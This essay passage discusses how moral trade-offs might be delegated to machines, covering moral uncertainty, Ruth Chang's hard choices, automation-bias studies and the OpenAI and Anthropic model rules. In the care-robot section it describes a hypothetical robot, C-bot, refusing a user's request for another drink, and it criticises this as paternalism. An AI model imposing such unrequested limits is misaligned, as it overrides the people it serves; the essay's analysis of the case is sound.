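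Experts can fairly rule out some weights, such as one that rests on a false belief about how soon doctors would catch a missed illness. An ethicist might also show a man that his weight conflicts with other choices he stands by. But if he knows the facts and his views are consistent, experts have no comparable ground for excluding him. They would have to judge his values unacceptable, and so would face Estlund's problem of deciding which points of view are "qualified".

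A legislature or a public body seems better placed to set the range, and it may find this easier than choosing a single weight. Members who would never agree on 6, 8 or 10 might all accept a range of 6 to 10. They should set the range before they know which products it will favour.

### Weighing moral views by how likely they are to be right

In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argue that we should treat doubt about morality much as we treat doubt about facts. You give each moral view a credence, which is how likely you think it is to be right. You then score each option according to each view, multiply the scores by the credences, and choose the option with the highest total.

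Suppose the designer is 60% confident that the right weight is 3 and 40% confident that it is 10, and must choose between the doctors and the original machine. The expected harm is 0.6 × 220 + 0.4 × 500 = 332 with the doctors and 0.6 × 260 + 0.4 × 400 = 316 with the machine. She should use the machine, although she thinks the doctors are probably better, because it prevents 100 units of harm if 10 is right and adds only 40 if 3 is right.

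This calculation measures harm in false alarms, so it assumes that a false alarm is equally bad on both views and that the views differ over how bad a missed illness is. If instead a missed illness is equally bad on both views, the designer should measure harm in missed illnesses, and a false alarm counts as a third of a missed illness on one view and a tenth on the other.

| | Harm if the weight is 3 | Harm if the weight is 10 | Expected harm |
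|---|---|---|---|
| Measured in false alarms: doctors | 220 | 500 | 332 |
| Measured in false alarms: machine | 260 | 400 | 316 |
| Measured in missed illnesses: doctors | 73.3 | 50 | 64 |
| Measured in missed illnesses: machine | 86.7 | 40 | 68 |

Now the doctors win, although the credences and the two weights are the same. Each view specifies only how the two harms compare. Neither includes a common scale for comparing the two views, so the answer depends on which scale the designer picks.

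When views can't be compared directly, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest rescaling each one so that its scores vary by the same amount across the options. With only two options, the more probable view then wins, so the designer would keep the doctors. This treats the views evenly, but it ignores the possibility that much more is at stake according to one of them.

An improbable view with very high stakes can also determine the decision. Jane's doctor thought that switching off her defibrillator was a kind of assisted suicide. Suppose a designer gives 1% credence to a view on which switching it off causes 1,000 units of harm, and 99% to a view on which leaving it on causes 5 units of harm through pain. The expected harm is 10 units for switching it off and 4.95 for leaving it on. The designer's devices would therefore keep shocking every dying patient because of a view she almost entirely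 rejects.

Some philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson, reject this approach because they think what we ought to do depends on which moral view is true, whatever our credences. The more immediate problem for a designer is that the credences are her own. If being certain wouldn't entitle her to decide for Jane, being 60% confident doesn't either. The method is more useful to people who already have the right to decide and are unsure what to do. But it doesn't help them in a hard case, where there is no correct ranking to be uncertain about.

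### Asking a person to make the hard choices

Ruth Chang wants machines to recognise hard cases and hand them to people. In *Human in the Loop!*, she distinguishes using machines to inform a decision from using them to make it. Some technologists want to ban the second use. Chang thinks no government could enforce such a ban worldwide, and that it comes too late, since software already decides who gets a mortgage.

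People already take part in machine decisions. A soldier may have to launch an autonomous weapon or be able to abort its attack, and a programmer may enter the weights for different factors. Ruth Chang proposes a new reason to involve people. Current systems can rank one option above another, below it, or equal to it. According to The Dartmouth's *Oxford professor Ruth Chang discusses AI and human values* (2024), she wants a fourth possible result, in which the machine defers to a person.

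Chang thinks the way the options compare can justify letting a machine flip a coin when we are ignorant or when the options can't be compared at all, but never when they are on a par. Her reason is that people facing a hard choice can commit to an option, which a coin can't do. Cheng, in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, reports a 2025 talk in which Chang said that people either commit or drift. If you commit to making a life with Harry, you give yourself a new reason to be with him, but if you drift into living with him, he is still merely on a par with Tom and Dick. A machine might predict that you would commit to Harry, but Chang thinks its prediction can't create the reason that your commitment would.

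This account suits Jane's decision about her own death. Once a patient can't speak, predicting what she would choose may be the best anyone can do, but relatives aren't very good at it. David Shalowitz and colleagues found in a 2006 review that patients' representatives predicted their treatment choices correctly about 68% of the time. It is much better to ask the patient while she can still answer, and with a defibrillator there are years in which to do so.

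Chang's account is less convincing when the decision affects other people. A hospital manager might commit to giving a kidney to Ann, but Ben can fairly ask why the manager's commitment should count against him. If neither patient has a better claim, a lottery seems fairer. Chang may be able to accept this, because she allows flipping a coin for other reasons, such as saving time, and fairness is a better reason.

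Another obstacle is that most software ranks options by giving each a number, so one option must score higher or the two must tie. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) describe parity as a radical departure from existing ranking technology. They also argue that machines need people to supply value judgments, because the size of a difference between two descriptions is an unreliable guide to its importance. For example, two medical records might be identical except that one patient has refused resuscitation.

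A designer could approximate Chang's proposal by storing a range of weights and having the machine refer the decision to a person whenever different weights favor different options. Some of these cases wouldn't be hard in Chang's sense, because people also disagree when one of them is wrong. Referring them would often be harmless, but patients need different help in the two kinds of case. If a patient lacks information, her doctor should give it to her, but if her options are on a par, more information may only delay her decision.

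Tech Policy Press' *Should we leave it to AI to make our hard choices* draws on Chang to argue that whether a decision is suitable for a machine depends on how the choice is structured and which values are involved, not on how high the stakes are. For example, people sensibly let implanted defibrillators read heart rhythms, although a mistake can be fatal.

### Four ways to set up a care robot

Asking users can mean anything from adding a line to a manual to giving them complete control. Millar proposes a twelve-part form for designers to fill in before they decide how much to involve users. Designers describe the user's situation, list their own interests separately from the harms and benefits to the user, and consider what a person doing the robot's job would normally be allowed to decide. They then choose among four general responses.

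- Experts, designers or policymakers decide how the feature behaves, and the user gets minimal information about it.
- They still decide, but the user gets detailed information.
- The user gets detailed information and sets the feature in consultation with experts.
- The user gets detailed information and can set or override the feature without experts.

Millar fills in the form for C-bot, the robot that refused to bring Mia another drink. He concludes that the designers should at least let her set her drink limit in consultation with experts, and may let her set it alone, because being refused alcohol frustrates her and could cause physical withdrawal symptoms. His comparison of C-bot to a home-care nurse also supports this conclusion.

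He also allows the company a safeguard against lawsuits. If Mia were uninjured and drinking at home, she could eventually become too drunk to walk to the kitchen for more alcohol. C-bot could give her a task of similar difficulty and refuse to bring more if she failed it. This is ingenious because it restores the limit she would ordinarily face without imposing someone else's view of how much she should drink.

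Millar's reason for discounting the risk of another fall is weak, though. He argues that Mia would risk hurting herself while drunk whether or not she had a robot, but without C-bot she would be in hospital, or at home and barely able to reach a bottle. The company therefore has reason to worry about supplying her, even if that reason doesn't outweigh her right to decide.

Millar wants scrutiny to be proportional to the possible harm, so a jukebox robot would need far less than a defibrillator. He would have ethicists handle the most difficult designs and train engineers to handle common ones, without choosing for anyone. For instance, they could write a standard process for implant off switches. It would alert engineers that such a switch matters to dying patients, who would still decide when to use it. Millar acknowledges that nobody has yet validated the form in practice, and that two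 careful reviews of the same robot could reach different conclusions.

### Do people use the final say?

People often accept the option a designer has preselected. In 2013, Scott Halpern and colleagues reported an experiment in which 132 seriously ill patients filled in real advance directives, the documents that set out what care they want near death. Comfort care was chosen by 77% of patients when the form had it already selected, 61% when nothing was selected, and 43% when life-extending care was selected. So a defibrillator that keeps giving shocks unless the patient objects will probably shock some patients who would have refused shocks on a form with nothing selected.

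A machine's suggestions influence professionals too. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from about 82% to 46%.

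Some people do resist bad advice. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child neglect see a computer's risk score for each family. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong, and Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. The staff also had other information about the families, which probably helped.

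Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in 2022 and concluded from the research that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect. He also warned that such oversight can make a flawed system look legitimate. Companies rely on it too. When OpenAI offered healthcare versions of its models to developers in November 2026, it noted that they don't replace professional medical judgment, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. A notice like this leaves each hospital to make sure its doctors still use their judgment.

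These studies mostly concern factual errors, where researchers can tell that the person should have overruled the machine. In a disputed moral case, nobody can score overrides that way. A designer can still test whether people are choosing at all by changing the default for some of them and seeing whether their answers change. She can also leave the form blank, or ask doctors for their own view before showing them the machine's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that techniques of this kind reduced overreliance on AI, though people liked them less.

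### Delegating for a limited time

A hospital that can't settle a moral dispute might still let a machine act under certain conditions. It could use the machine only for certain patients, set an expiry date for its permission, hear appeals, and keep staff who can take over. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019) list similar protections for AI systems that involve hard choices, including open channels for feedback, public accountability and a readiness to revisit the design. They also distinguish exit, the ability to leave a system, from voice, the ability to complain about it. Voice matters most where people can't easily leave, as on a transplant list.

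OpenAI applies a version of this to models that take actions for users. Its *Model Release Notes* compares such a model to a consultant with an agreed scope of work. The model should take only the actions and incur only the costs that the user has accepted, and it should prefer reversible steps.

An expiry date is more useful than a promise to keep the system under review, because the people who want to keep the machine have to justify it again. Laboratories used the race adjustment in kidney equations for more than twenty years before a task force replaced it. If the adjustment had expired every five years unless somebody justified it, people might have noticed much sooner how weak its evidence was.

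The reviewers can read appeals, count how often staff override the machine, and ask patients whether they knew they had a choice, even though they can't check whether a contested weight was correct. Appeals give a lopsided picture because a healthy woman who has an unnecessary operation may complain, while a man whose illness the machine missed may not find out for years. A hospital that adjusts its machine in response to complaints could therefore unintentionally make it raise too few alarms.

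Withdrawing a machine may also become harder if doctors lose skill while using it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so something else may explain the fall. Even so, a hospital that wants to be able to withdraw its machine should keep giving doctors cases to decide without it.

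Provisional delegation is least suitable when the harm is permanent. A food charity that dislikes its first month of automated deliveries can change the rule for the next month. But reviewing a defibrillator's settings after a year can't help patients who died in pain during that year, so patients have to consent before the settings are used.

### Leaving the decision with people

The designer can also decline to delegate the decision. In *How to prevent AI from taking over the world*, Chang (2021) argued that if we can't teach machines to internalise human values, we must ensure that AI is of limited use to us. She later sounds less hopeful about restraint, as she thinks decision-making machines will spread whatever anyone does. Even if she is right about the world as a whole, a particular hospital can still refuse to use such a machine.

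Refusing to build the machine has a drawback, because it leaves the decision to people, who are often inconsistent. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of American asylum decisions by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, found that Colombians in Miami had a 5% chance of asylum with one judge and an 88% chance with another in the same building. Nobody had authorised either judge's way of weighing the risks, and luck largely determined which judge an applicant got.

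Inconsistency does some harm no matter who is right about how to weigh missed illnesses against false alarms. Suppose two equally skilled doctors each read scans for 1,000 patients. One raises the alarm readily, missing 20 illnesses and raising 200 false alarms. The other raises it reluctantly, missing 60 and raising 50. On average they miss 40 and raise 125. If both used a threshold in between, each might miss 30 and raise 100, fewer errors of both kinds. The figures are invented, but the pattern is common, because doctors near either extreme usually accept many more errors of one kind to avoid a few of the other.

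The hospital could get this benefit without a machine by agreeing on a common threshold for doctors to apply, or by having two doctors discuss each borderline scan. Automation is a better remedy when there are too many cases to handle this way, or when people keep departing from the rule for no good reason.

Some variation is also worth keeping. If the first doctor's patients fear a missed cancer and the second's fear surgery, the different thresholds may give both groups what they want. Before treating inconsistency as a flaw, the designer should find out whether the decisions vary with the patients or only with the doctors. In the Miami figures, the decisions seem to vary only with the judges, since judges there didn't choose their applicants.

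### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

The makers of a chatbot can't avoid moral questions, because users will ask them and a refusal is also a response. OpenAI publishes its rules for such cases in the Model Spec. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company accepts that its models often work where people can't agree on one morally correct answer, and that intelligence alone doesn't settle which trade-offs to make.

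OpenAI's main response is to return the choice to the person using the model. It wants its models to follow a chain of command, with OpenAI's fixed rules first, then developers' instructions, then users'. The fixed rules are mostly prohibitions, such as a ban on helping someone build a bomb. Much of the rest is a default that users can change. If a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write one without asking for an ethical justification. OpenAI explains that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality on a very broad scale.

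The latest edition of OpenAI's guidance, from 29 October 2026, is grouped under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Releasebot records that it also clarifies how a model should use judgment in unfamiliar situations while staying faithful to human direction and oversight. The five values can conflict, as when a user insists on something that will hurt him, so somebody at OpenAI still has to decide how the model should balance them.

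Any OpenAI employee can propose changes to the Spec, dozens have written parts of it, and staff from many departments approve the final text. OpenAI reports that staff can often reach consensus once they write the trade-offs down precisely. Writing them down is a good way to expose confusion, but people who work for the same company and sell the same product may share blind spots. OpenAI also collects public feedback and revised some passages in September 2025 after a public consultation. It publishes its rules and reasons, which meets one of Daniels and Sabin's conditions for a fair procedure. A user who objects to a fixed rule can complain, but OpenAI decides what to do about the complaint.

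Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment. In the constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, it generally prefers cultivating good values to writing strict rules, though it keeps a few absolute prohibitions. It wants Claude to hold calibrated uncertainty across different moral views, much as MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord recommend. It also wants Claude to have a strong default towards conventional behaviour and the basic norms that most people share, and to treat any conclusion that seriously conflicts with those norms as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. This is close in spirit to Sen's approach, since Claude would mostly not act on unusual moral conclusions. On divisive political and social questions, Claude should normally present the different positions fairly and keep its own opinion to itself.

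Anthropic's staff wrote the constitution, with comments from outside experts and from earlier Claude models. Neither company claims that moral experts agree on its document, or that such agreement would entitle it to decide for its users. Both rely mainly on their own employees to judge how far users' freedom should extend.

Leaving the choice to the user works well when Jane asks a chatbot whether to have her defibrillator switched off. The model can explain what the shocks are like and what cardiologists recommend, and she can decide. It works less well if a hospital uses the same model to rank patients for treatment. The hospital is then the user, and under OpenAI's chain of command, the patients can't give the model instructions. The fixed rules and the value of harm minimization may protect them from some bad decisions, but the hospital will set the trade-off weight.
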